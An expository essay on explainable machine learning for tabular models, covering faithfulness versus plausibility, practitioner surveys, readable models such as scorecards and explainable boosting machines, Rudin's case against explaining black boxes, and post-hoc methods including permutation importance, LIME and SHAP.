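# Explaining AI models to their own developers, and why explanations are not enough to audit decisions

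## What it means for a model to be explainable to its developers

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to make the behaviour of trained computer models understandable to people. A developer chooses a form for the model, such as a collection of decision trees or a neural network, and supplies examples with known outcomes. A training procedure, not the developer, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs fit the examples. Lenders, hospitals, insurers and courts use such models, and the models' developers use explanations to look for faults.

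Older systems were easier to explain than trained models, which have no list of hand-written rules to consult. MYCIN, an experimental 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis, because people had written those rules by hand.

### Why access is not understanding

A lender might train a model on past loans to estimate whether applicants will repay. The model combines several hundred decision trees and uses forty input features (values supplied for each applicant, such as income, existing debts and months at the current address). One applicant scores 0.46, below the cut-off of 0.50, so the lender refuses her. The developers have all the parameters and training data, and they can rerun the calculation and get 0.46 again. But if a loan officer asks them why she fell short, they can only list her path through each of the several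 hundred trees and the small amount it added or subtracted. That list is a complete and correct answer, but it doesn't help the officer understand the refusal.

Much of the difficulty in explaining a model comes from its size. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposed a strict standard under which a model is transparent only if a person can take the input and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Large models of any type fail this standard. Lipton's examples included unwieldy rule lists, deep decision trees and linear models with very many features, and Lipton thought that a compact neural network could be more transparent than any of them.

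No one chose the parameters either. In ordinary software, a developer puzzled by a line of code can ask the colleague who wrote it. Jessica Newman points out in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* that AI developers design the model and its learning environment but typically do not set the value of specific parameters. Nobody at the lender had a reason for the 0.46, so a developer there cannot ask a colleague to explain it.

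Even a developer with unlimited time would have to decide what counts as the reason for a decision. Suppose the applicant would have passed with either a higher income or a longer job history. "Her income was too low" and "she has not been in her job long enough" are then both true but incomplete. *Explainability*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, notes that one prediction can have several partial explanations that are all correct and convey different information. The chapter also distinguishes how a model uses an input from why it should. Its example is a model that predicts reoffending and has age boundaries at 24 and 40. Anyone with access to the model can find the boundaries, but explaining why they fall there requires studying the training data and the learning algorithm, and that explanation may become as hard to follow as the model itself.

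### The terms

An explanation is any statement, score, picture or rule that gives the reason for a model's output or describes how the model works in general. It presents only a selection of what the model computes. A *local explanation* concerns one output, such as a particular applicant's score. A *global explanation* concerns the model's behaviour as a whole, such as which features most affect its scores across all applicants. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggested that someone who must justify a particular loan refusal needs a local explanation, while someone looking for bias or scientific understanding needs a global one.

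Developers can get explanations by building an *interpretable model*, one simple enough that a person can read how it computes its output. An example is a scorecard that adds up points for five facts and compares the total with a threshold. Alternatively, developers can train whatever model performs best and then apply a separate method to it, which yields a *post-hoc explanation*. In the Bank of England working paper *Machine learning explainability in finance*, Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019) did this for a model of mortgage defaults. They changed its inputs to estimate each feature's influence on the output, without examining the model's inner workings.

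Researchers do not agree on what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the words interchangeably. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "interpretable" only for models with a readable design and "explainability" only for post-hoc methods, and they find no consensus on what an explanation is. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a 2026 comparison of readable models, still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept, ten years after Lipton made the same complaint. Here, "interpretable" describes only a model that a person can read, and "explainability" is broader. A model is explainable to someone if that person can get explanations that serve their purpose, either by reading the model or by using post-hoc methods.

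*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Suppose the lender attaches a text generator to its model and trains the generator on reasons that human loan officers once wrote. For the refused applicant, it might produce a fluent sentence about high debts that an experienced officer might find convincing, even though the applicant's score depended on her months at the current address. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing the two properties is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may then be the worst case. They add that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model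 well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) confirms that researchers still have no agreed measure of faithfulness.

### Who asks, and what they ask

Some models need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of sorting mail by postal code, where engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and trust the system without being able to follow each output. They argue that explanation is needed when nobody can fully specify what the system should do. A lender can measure how often its model correctly predicts repayment on past loans, but it can't list every way the model might go wrong next year or reduce fairness to one number for the training procedure to maximise. Lipton similarly traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between accuracy on test data and the real consequences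 of using a model.

What an explanation must contain then depends on who is asking.

| Who asks | Their questions about the loan model | What an answer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What does the model rely on? Why did it fail on these cases? What will it do on new data? Is it fit to release? | Technical detail, across many cases, that points to a change in the data, the features or the training |
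| User, such as a loan officer | Should I rely on this score or override it? | The main factors behind one score, and the conditions in which the model tends to err |
| Affected person | Why did the lender refuse me? Did it have my facts right? What could I change? | The few facts that decided one case, in plain words |
| Auditor | Are the decisions correct, fair and lawful? | Evidence about the decisions and their outcomes, overall and by group, as well as about the model |

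Developers' questions differ from other people's because developers can act on the answers by changing the model. Newman compared published lists of goals for explainable AI from engineering, deployment and governance. The engineering list stresses controlling the system and continuing to improve it. Only the governance list stresses the agency of the people whom decisions affect. All three groups use the word "explainability", but a method that satisfies one of them may do little for the others. At a workshop described in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020), 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers similarly proposed several definitions of explainability, each of which referred to a context and to the people with a stake in the model.

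### What developers did with explanations before 2020

The best-known evidence on how explanations are used in practice is now six years old. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists in technology and financial services whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other thirty or so, from about twenty companies and non-profits, described how their organisations had used explanations.

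The data scientists in the first group mostly wanted help with the developer's questions listed above. They struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs. They also wanted to know which features to drop, and one wondered whether five features would work as well as sixty. Several worried about drift (a gradual change in the incoming data after release). One organisation could measure how far each feature had drifted, but not whether the drifting features mattered to the model. Those in finance also needed approval from internal risk and legal teams before releasing their models.

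In the second group, the most common users of explanations were machine-learning engineers and research scientists, who used them to check that a model had learned something sensible. Domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators came next. The most common technique was feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to an output. The interviewees reported deploying only local explanations, not global ones.

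One organisation in the study helped financial institutions explain credit-risk models. Data scientists trained a model to the accuracy they wanted. Before launch, risk analysts then reviewed attributions to check whether the model used the features a human would use for the same task. Loan officers and other decision-makers also had access to the attributions. Applicants were not given them as the reasoning behind the output, although the organisation hoped to offer this eventually.

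The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations from the people affected:

- Explanations often departed from what domain experts believed, partly because models had picked up spurious features (ones that predict the outcome in the training data for no reason that holds in use). Some organisations therefore wanted an expert to vet each explanation first.
- Some methods were too slow. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the computation took too long, and the customers it turned up were mostly outliers who resembled nobody.
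- Explanations can leak information about the training data or the model.
- Many organisations had never settled what they wanted an explanation for.

An explanation that exposes a spurious feature is useful to an engineer because it reveals a fault in the model, but it would embarrass the lender if sent to a refused applicant. Organisations may therefore have kept explanations internal partly because they succeeded in revealing faults.

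The sample may not be representative. Most of the organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, and some interviewees were professors describing their consulting work. The interviews also predate the wide use of large language models. Still, the emphasis on debugging has lasted. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners for their 2026 paper, and more than half named debugging as a goal, while fewer than one in ten named compliance with regulations.

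### What developers could do with explanations in 2025

Developers may use explanations without being helped by them. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (Weber, 2025) approached this issue through three online surveys, the first of which asked how much people wanted explanations. Ninety-six people answered questions about nine applications of AI, and 116 answered a longer version that added five ordinary programs, such as email and a web browser. About half of the respondents to the longer version were students. Respondents with a computing background wanted fewer explanations than others did for the ordinary programs, but about as many for the AI systems.

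In the second survey, 17 computer science students and professionals were shown two popular post-hoc tools, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the original near a single input, and SHAP computes attributions from Shapley values, a method for dividing a total among contributors. Roughly equal numbers were for and against the tools. Two-thirds saw no benefit for judging how far to trust the system. People with several years of data science experience were more confident in reading the output, and half of the experienced developers saw at least some benefit for finding faults.

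Weber's third survey tested this. He planted faults in a standard dataset of Californian house prices. He replaced the median income in a quarter of the entries with a median house value above 200,000. He also swapped the labels of longitude, one of the most important features, and number of households, one of the least important. The swap should have looked odd, since the model now seemed to depend heavily on latitude and hardly at all on longitude. Twenty-one participants examined the original and altered data with LIME and SHAP. They rated their own understanding highly, found the explanations plausible and expressed confidence in the model, but only two found a planted fault with SHAP, and one with LIME.

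Fourteen of the 21 participants were students, and neither tool is a dedicated debugger, so the result is weak evidence of how an experienced team would do. Weber suspects that experienced users mainly confirm suspicions they already have. Still, the participants felt they understood a model whose faults they had missed, and that finding is harder to dismiss.

### A working test

An explanation should let a developer both predict the model's behaviour on inputs she has not seen and choose a repair that works. This is a more demanding test than asking developers whether the explanation helped them, which is evidently not enough.

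For the first part, a developer of the loan model could study explanations of a few dozen past scores. She then receives fifty new applications without scores or explanations and predicts which ones the model will score below the cut-off. A colleague who has seen the same past applications and scores, but no explanations, does the same. If her predictions are no more accurate than his, the explanations added nothing to what she could learn from the scores alone. Doshi-Velez and Kim call predicting a model's output forward simulation, and they require the person to predict the output even when it is wrong. They also propose counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and must name a change to the input that would produce a different output.

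A good reason to withhold explanations of the new cases is that an explanation can reveal the answer without conveying anything that applies to the next case. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words whenever a model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly get better at knowing when to trust the model, but none of the highlights would accurately show how it works.

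In an early study, *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether five explanation methods helped people predict a model's output on text and tabular data. They found clear improvements only for LIME on tabular data and, in counterfactual tests, for a method based on prototypes (representative examples). Users' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help, which fits what Weber saw five years later. Some researchers now replace the human predictor with a language model, which is cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model can bypass the explanation, in which case a good score doesn't show what a developer would learn from it.

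Developers need to fix a model's failures as well as predict them. A developer may predict that the model will give low scores to people who have recently moved house and still not know whether to drop a feature, correct the records or collect more data. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that most methods only display information, without specifying what someone could change in response or who has the authority to change it. A repair works if the failure disappears on new cases and the model does not get worse elsewhere.

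One of the companies that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about their use of explanations came close to both parts of the test. It built software to analyze drivers' faces in video, and heat maps showed its engineers that a detector for raised cheeks was responding to the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. An engineer who knows this can predict that the detector may fail when a driver raises her cheeks without smiling. To limit such problems in detecting drowsiness, the company trained a separate model for each sign that experts considered important, such as closed eyes or a yawn, and combined the outputs with a simple model so that engineers could see which signs had produced the final result. The interview study doesn't report error rates from before and after the change, so we don't know whether it worked.

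## Choosing a model that can be read directly

Developers who can read a model do not need a separate method to explain it. The lender's model in the earlier example combined several hundred trees, and nobody could sum up why it had turned an applicant down. If a one-page model had predicted repayment equally well, the lender could have used it instead, and the loan officer could have read the reason from it at once. For tabular data (rows of cases, with one column per feature), the three main readable forms are short decision trees, point-based scorecards and generalized additive models.

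### Trees, scorecards and additive models

A decision tree sorts cases by one feature at a time, for example by whether an applicant has missed a payment in the past year, until each case reaches a leaf that holds a prediction. Anyone can trace a case through a tree with seven leaves, but a tree with hundreds of leaves is no longer readable. Older programs such as CART, from 1984, add one split after another by rule of thumb and often end up with more leaves than they need. Newer programs search for the tree that minimises

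share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the price of a leaf. If λ is 0.01, the tree gets an extra leaf only when that leaf removes at least one percentage point of error. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin sets out this kind of objective in a paper that became the best-known argument for readable models, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). One result is a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest.

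A scorecard adds up small whole-number points. One of Rudin's examples predicts arrest within three years of release from prison, using three facts about earlier arrests and two about age. A person released at 40 or older with no earlier arrests scores −1, which corresponds to a risk of 11.9%, and the highest score, 4, to 95.3%. Experts have written scorecards by hand since at least 1928, but a program called RiskSLIM produced this one by searching for the whole-number points that best fit the data while using few features.

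Scorecards and other linear models are rigid. If age enters a linear model as a number, each extra year must change the score by the same amount. A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each feature a curve instead, so that the predicted risk of reoffending can fall with age and then level off, which Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, considers more realistic. With terms for pairs of features, the formula is

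g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of a yes. The link function g converts E[y] to a scale on which contributions can be added. The intercept β₀ is the same for everyone, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and fᵢⱼ is an adjustment that depends on features i and j together. A developer can draw every fⱼ as a graph and every fᵢⱼ as a heat map. Terms that combine three or more features are much harder to draw, so readable models usually stop at pairs.

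### One applicant in log-odds

For yes-or-no outcomes, g usually converts a probability p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Log-odds of zero mean a probability of 0.50, and negative log-odds mean a lower probability. Suppose a lender's additive model predicts the probability of default, and the model's terms for one applicant are as follows.

| Term | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
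| Intercept | −1.0 |
| Arrears on another debt | +0.8 |
| Short employment | +0.5 |
| Income | −0.3 |
| Total | 0.0 |

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^−total), which gives 0.50. Without the arrears term, the total would be −0.8 and the probability about 0.31. The loan officer can tell the applicant that her arrears weighed most heavily, and this describes how the model calculated the result.

However, even in a fully readable model, removing a term has a different effect from changing the applicant's circumstances. Developers normally shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero. If a fifth of past applicants were in arrears and each got +0.8, the other four-fifths must have got −0.2. An otherwise identical applicant with no arrears would therefore have a total of −1.0 and a probability of about 0.27, not the 0.31 that results from removing the term. Arrears contributed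 +0.8 to the original applicant's total, but having none would have lowered it by 1.0.

### Training an explainable boosting machine

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that a program builds from many tiny decision trees. A group at Microsoft, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the first implementation, and Amsterdam later tried an EBM for screening welfare applications. Training on past loans would go like this:

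1. The program divides the values of each continuous feature, such as months in the current job, into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of cases. The bins then stay fixed.
2. It starts with one prediction for everybody and a contribution of zero for every bin.
3. For each loan it computes a residual, the gap between the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) and the predicted probability.
4. It grows a shallow tree that predicts the residuals from the first feature alone. If people in new jobs defaulted more often than predicted, the tree assigns their bins a positive value. The program multiplies this value by a small learning rate, such as 0.01, and adds the result to those bins.
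5. It recomputes the residuals and does the same with the second feature, then the third, and returns to the first after the last. For the best accuracy, Nori and colleagues recommended 5,000 such rounds.
6. With the single-feature curves in place, the program ranks pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they could explain, and adds the most useful ones.

The program also repeats the training on random resamples of the data and averages the results. Averaging reduces overfitting (fitting chance patterns in the training data), and the spread between the repetitions provides error bars for the curves.

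Since each tree in the first five steps used only one feature, the program can add thousands of trees together into one table per feature, with a single number for each bin. To score an applicant, it looks up her numbers and sums them. An EBM trains on each feature in turn, so correlated features tend to share the effect. Ordinary boosting picks whichever feature reduces the error most at each step, so a strong feature can absorb the effect of a weaker, correlated one.

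### The pneumonia model

The standard historical case for readable models comes from a project of the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, told the story in 2015. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple linear model. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than one who survived; guessing gives 0.5.)

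A less accurate system that produced readable rules had been trained on the same kind of data and had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana recalled in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, that the project's doctors judged the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to send asthmatics home would have put them in danger.

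The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma effect from the neural network, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. For instance, it might have underestimated the risk to pregnant women if they had also received especially aggressive care, and no rule had revealed such an error. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, where a developer could change the weight on asthma directly.

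Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairwise terms on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. It used 46 features and ten of the 1,035 possible pairs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest (an average of many large trees) and the 0.843 of logistic regression. The asthma effect appeared again, this time as a graph that a doctor could delete or redraw. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, probably for similar reasons, and nobody had noticed these effects in the 1990s. The heart-rate graph revealed that staff had entered zero for every patient whose rate was normal or unmeasured, so the data contained no values between 40 and 120.

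Repairing such a model still takes outside knowledge. Few asthmatics in the data had gone without intensive care, so developers could not use the data to find the correct height for a redrawn curve. Retraining without the asthma feature might not help, because correlated features such as chronic lung disease could take over part of its effect. Whether the model needed repair depended on its use. Caruana (2022) noted in a lecture that the same model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict what happens under the care that patients actually receive.

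Doctors questioned the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. A false pattern that looked medically sensible could have passed the same review. A model can also be too large for anyone to keep in mind as a whole, even when its sums are exact. In a second study in the same paper, on hospital readmissions, the model had more than 4,000 terms, and the researchers presented only the six largest risk-raising terms for each of three patients.

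### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build readable models instead of explaining black boxes, meaning models that are secret or too complicated to understand. Her first reason is that any explanation that doesn't fully match the original model is sometimes wrong, and users cannot tell when. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it misdescribes one case in ten. If an explanation did match the model everywhere, developers could use it in place of the original.

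An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and said that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so a model that never uses race can produce the same pattern. ProPublica had summarised trends in the scores but had not established how COMPAS computed them.

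Rudin's other arguments are practical. Developers who explain a black box have two models to debug. Judges cannot see what a secret score leaves out, so they cannot adjust for it. Complicated inputs also make mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, most forms will contain an error. Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how well readable models performed on the same task.

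The dilemma applies most strongly to explanations that are simplified copies of a model. A Shapley value, which divides one output among the input features, is not meant to be a copy, and a program can sometimes compute it exactly. It may still omit most of what a user needs to know, which is another of Rudin's complaints, but that makes it incomplete rather than false. COMPAS is also an awkward example of excessive complexity because, as Rudin notes, experts designed it by hand and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The three-rule list had similar error rates to COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida, which is a good reason to avoid a secret score but little evidence about boosted trees or neural networks.

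Her recommendation therefore depends on whether accurate readable models exist.

### Why many models can fit equally well

The statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that very different models often predict the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues demonstrated it in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), using credit data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. They trained seven types of model to predict default from 23 features. Test accuracy ranged from 69.7% for a random forest to 73.8% for a readable additive model, with boosted trees at 72.3% and an eight-layer neural network at 72.2%. The margins of error were around two points, so most of the differences mean little. A single decision tree with seven leaves also reached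 about 72%.

These models reached similar accuracy but relied on different features. The researchers scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's error grew. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the boosted trees' error by 18%, but the additive model's by only 1%. Scrambling the share of available credit in use raised logistic regression's error by 23% and left the additive model's unchanged. So a developer who found that one model relied heavily on a feature could not conclude that predicting default requires it.

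Rudin and colleagues use this variety to argue that readable models should often be available. Suppose every complicated model has a simple one that makes nearly the same predictions. If the set of accurate models is large enough to include several complicated models with very different predictions, along with all the models that predict nearly the same as each of them, it must also include several simple ones. Noise makes such large sets more likely. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, so no model can predict default perfectly. A flexible model tends to fit the random part of the outcomes and then does worse on new cases, which pushes developers towards simpler models.

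The argument's weak point is its assumption that a simple model with similar accuracy exists. This seems reasonable for many tabular datasets, but a developer can only check it by fitting simple models and measuring their accuracy. Rudin also limits the argument to noisy problems, which excludes tasks like recognizing a chair in a photograph, where the same image always has the same label. She accepts that complex neural networks dominate in vision and language. Enouen and Liu (2025) similarly report in *INSTASHAP* that additive models with one- and two-feature terms often match the best results on tabular data but fall far behind neural networks on images and text.

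### Whether readable models lose accuracy

Breiman thought that developers had to give up accuracy for readability, writing that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". Rudin replies that Breiman was comparing complex models with linear models and CART trees, because computers in 2001 could not find the best small tree or additive model.

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared additive models with random forests and boosted trees on ten datasets. The results support her view on average but not on every dataset. The table gives the AUC, in per cent, for four of the datasets and the average for all ten.

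| Dataset | EBM | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, US census | 93.0 | 90.9 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS data | 74.3 | 72.7 | 67.4 | 74.5 |
| Deaths in intensive care, MIMIC-II | 83.4 | 79.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 |
| Hospital deaths, Support2 | 81.3 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 82.0 |
| Average of ten datasets | 86.6 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 86.6 |

The EBM and the boosted trees tied on average. On the MIMIC-II records, however, the random forest ranked 86 of every 100 pairs of patients correctly and the EBM about 83, a gap that might matter to a hospital. Adding pairwise terms, which these EBMs lacked, might have narrowed the gap. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021), a paper by EBM's developers on training with privacy protection, also reports that the boosted-tree program LightGBM beat ordinary EBMs in more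 than half of its experiments.

Advocates or developers of readable models took part in all of these comparisons, and the newest, on the FICO data, dates from 2024. None of the comparisons includes a tabular foundation model such as TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables so that it can make predictions for a new table without further training. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks have made no progress on many noisy problems and cannot make any, but she based this on the theory of equally good models. A readable model that is as accurate as boosted trees may still be less accurate than TabPFN.

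It makes sense for the lender to fit both a readable model and the strongest available complex one to its own data. If they perform equally well, there is little reason to choose the complex model. If the complex model is clearly better, the lender has to weigh the extra accuracy against explanations that may be incomplete or wrong. Finding a good readable model can take more computing and expert time, but some of that effort may improve the results. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and the larger gains came from reading the models and correcting the data.

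### What reading one model cannot settle

Chang and colleagues also tested whether equally accurate readable models show the same patterns in the data. They fitted several additive models to the records of 6,172 defendants in the COMPAS dataset and compared the curves. One model's graph for race was almost flat, which suggested no racial bias in the data. Another, fitted with smooth curves called splines, showed a strong effect of race. Their AUCs were 74.5% and 74.3%.

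The model with the flat graph was a variant of the EBM that chose the most useful feature at each step, as ordinary boosting does. Race had only a modest effect compared with other features, so stronger features that correlated with it could absorb that effect. The standard EBM, which uses each feature in turn, showed much larger effects of race. A flat graph for race therefore means the model makes little direct use of race. Its scores may still differ by race, because another feature can act as a proxy.

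The choice of model also affected small groups in ways that the overall error did not show. On the census data, the variant's prediction error was about 5% higher than the standard EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race the census recorded as "other".

The researchers had no simple way to tell which model was right about race. They recommended tree-based models such as the EBM, which one of them, Caruana, had helped to develop. One reason was that these models spread effects over more features, which makes possible bias easier to notice. Tree-based models also picked up sharp changes that splines smoothed away. In the intensive-care data, the EBM's curve for a measure of blood oxygen dropped suddenly at 332. This was the average value, which had been filled in for patients whom doctors had not tested, mostly because they were healthier. But tree-based models still produced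 abrupt jumps when the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, so a jump in a graph can come from the patients, the way staff kept the records or the training algorithm.

Developers can guard against this by examining many accurate models instead of one. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that averaging the models does not remove the ambiguity, because many different averages may fit equally well. A program called TreeFARMS instead lists every small decision tree whose combined penalty for error and size is close to the lowest possible. In one analysis of the COMPAS data, it found 1,365 such trees. A developer can check whether all of them rely on a given feature, and can discard those that break a rule, for example by predicting less risk for people with more prior offences. If several trees remain, accuracy gives little reason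 to prefer one, so the developer has to justify the choice on other grounds.

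## Explaining the predictions of a model built on tabular data

If boosted trees are clearly more accurate than any readable model, the lender may use them and explain their predictions with post-hoc methods. Its developers might want to know which features the model uses overall, why one applicant got her score, or what would have changed that score, and each question requires different methods. Nearly all of these methods alter some inputs, rerun the model and record how the output changes. The results therefore depend on which altered inputs the developers try.

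### What the model uses overall

Permutation importance is the scrambling method that Rudin and colleagues used on their models of the FICO data. A developer shuffles one column of the test data, such as income, so that each applicant gets some other applicant's income. The importance of income is the resulting increase in the model's error.

Many tree programs also report importance measures such as gain (how much the splits on a feature reduced the training error) and split count (how often the trees split on it). *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) showed that these measures can fall when a feature starts to matter more. In its example, one model predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. A second model is the same but adds 10 points for anyone with a cough. Cough matters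 more than fever in the second model, and permutation importance ranks it higher, but gain and split count both rank it lower.

Correlated features can also make permutation importance misleading. If a dataset contains the same income column twice and the outcome equals income, a model that reads only the first column and a model that averages both make identical predictions for every real applicant. But shuffling the first column raises the second model's squared error only a quarter as much as the first model's, because the second model still uses the intact copy. A developer who looked at the second model's scores might think that income mattered much less to it.

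Permutation importance also doesn't show whether a higher income raises or lowers the predicted risk of default. A *partial dependence plot* does. To draw one for months in the current job, the program sets every applicant's value to 6, leaves the other features alone and averages the model's outputs. It then repeats this for 12 months, 18 months and so on:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, the other features of applicant i)

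where f is the model, n is the number of applicants and v is the value given to feature j. Some of the applicants in this average could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with twenty years in the same job. The average can also hide opposite effects. If a longer job history lowers the risk for permanent staff and raises it equally for seasonal workers, and the groups are the same size, the plot is flat.

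An *accumulated local effects* (ALE) plot avoids most of the impossible applicants. The program divides months in the job into intervals, such as 0 to 12 and 12 to 24. For each applicant whose real value lies in an interval, it runs the model at both ends of that interval and records the difference between the two predictions. It averages the differences in each interval and adds up the averages from left to right. If going from 0 to 12 months lowers the risk by 0.04 on average, and going from 12 to 24 lowers it by another 0.02, the curve is 0.06 lower at 24 months than at zero. But each step is based on different applicants, so the curve doesn't show what 24 more months would do for any one applicant. As with partial dependence, opposite effects can also cancel out in the averages.

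### LIME

A refused applicant's score needs a local explanation. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, assumes that even a complicated model may be nearly linear in the neighbourhood of a single case. The program creates a few thousand altered versions of the applicant, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the outputs. Versions that resemble her count for more. The fitted model g is the one that minimises

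Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where x is the applicant, z is an altered version of her, f is the lender's model and D measures the distance between x and z. Ω penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of features in g. The weights of g are the explanation. The method needs no access to the inside of the model, and Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop in under three seconds, using 5,000 samples.

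The width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A version at distance σ has a weight of about 0.37, and one at twice that distance about 0.02. The choice of σ can reverse the explanation. For example, a model's predicted risk of default might fall by 2 percentage points per year of age up to 40 and then rise by half a point per year. For an applicant aged 45, a narrow neighbourhood gives a line that rises by half a point per year, which is how the model treats people like her. A very wide one, in which all ages from 20 to 70 count about equally, gives a line that falls by about 0.4 points per year, a broad trend that doesn't hold at her age. On real data with forty features, developers can't see the curve and may not know whether their line describes local behaviour or a broad trend.

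Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, found that LIME's results varied with the width of the neighbourhood and the random draw of samples. LIME's explanations were more credible for some cases than for others, even when the underlying model was accurate. A developer can rerun LIME with several random draws and widths, discard results that change, and check how well the line fits. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the model is strongly curved even close to the case, and suggested reporting the quality of the fit to users.

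### SHAP and the Shapley value

LIME's weights need not add up to anything in particular. SHAP gives each feature a credit, positive or negative, and the credits add up to the difference between the applicant's output and a starting value, usually the model's average output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing the difference from Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953 on how to share the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who contributed. For feature i, the rule is

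φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. Such a set is called a *coalition*, |S| is its size, and d is the total number of features. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, so φᵢ is the average change in expected output from adding i when features are added one at a time in random order.

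A model with two features, A and B, might have an expected output of 0.20 when neither is known, 0.30 when only A is known, 0.50 when only B is known and 0.80 when both are known.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| B, then A | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The credits sum to 0.60, which is the distance from 0.20 to 0.80.

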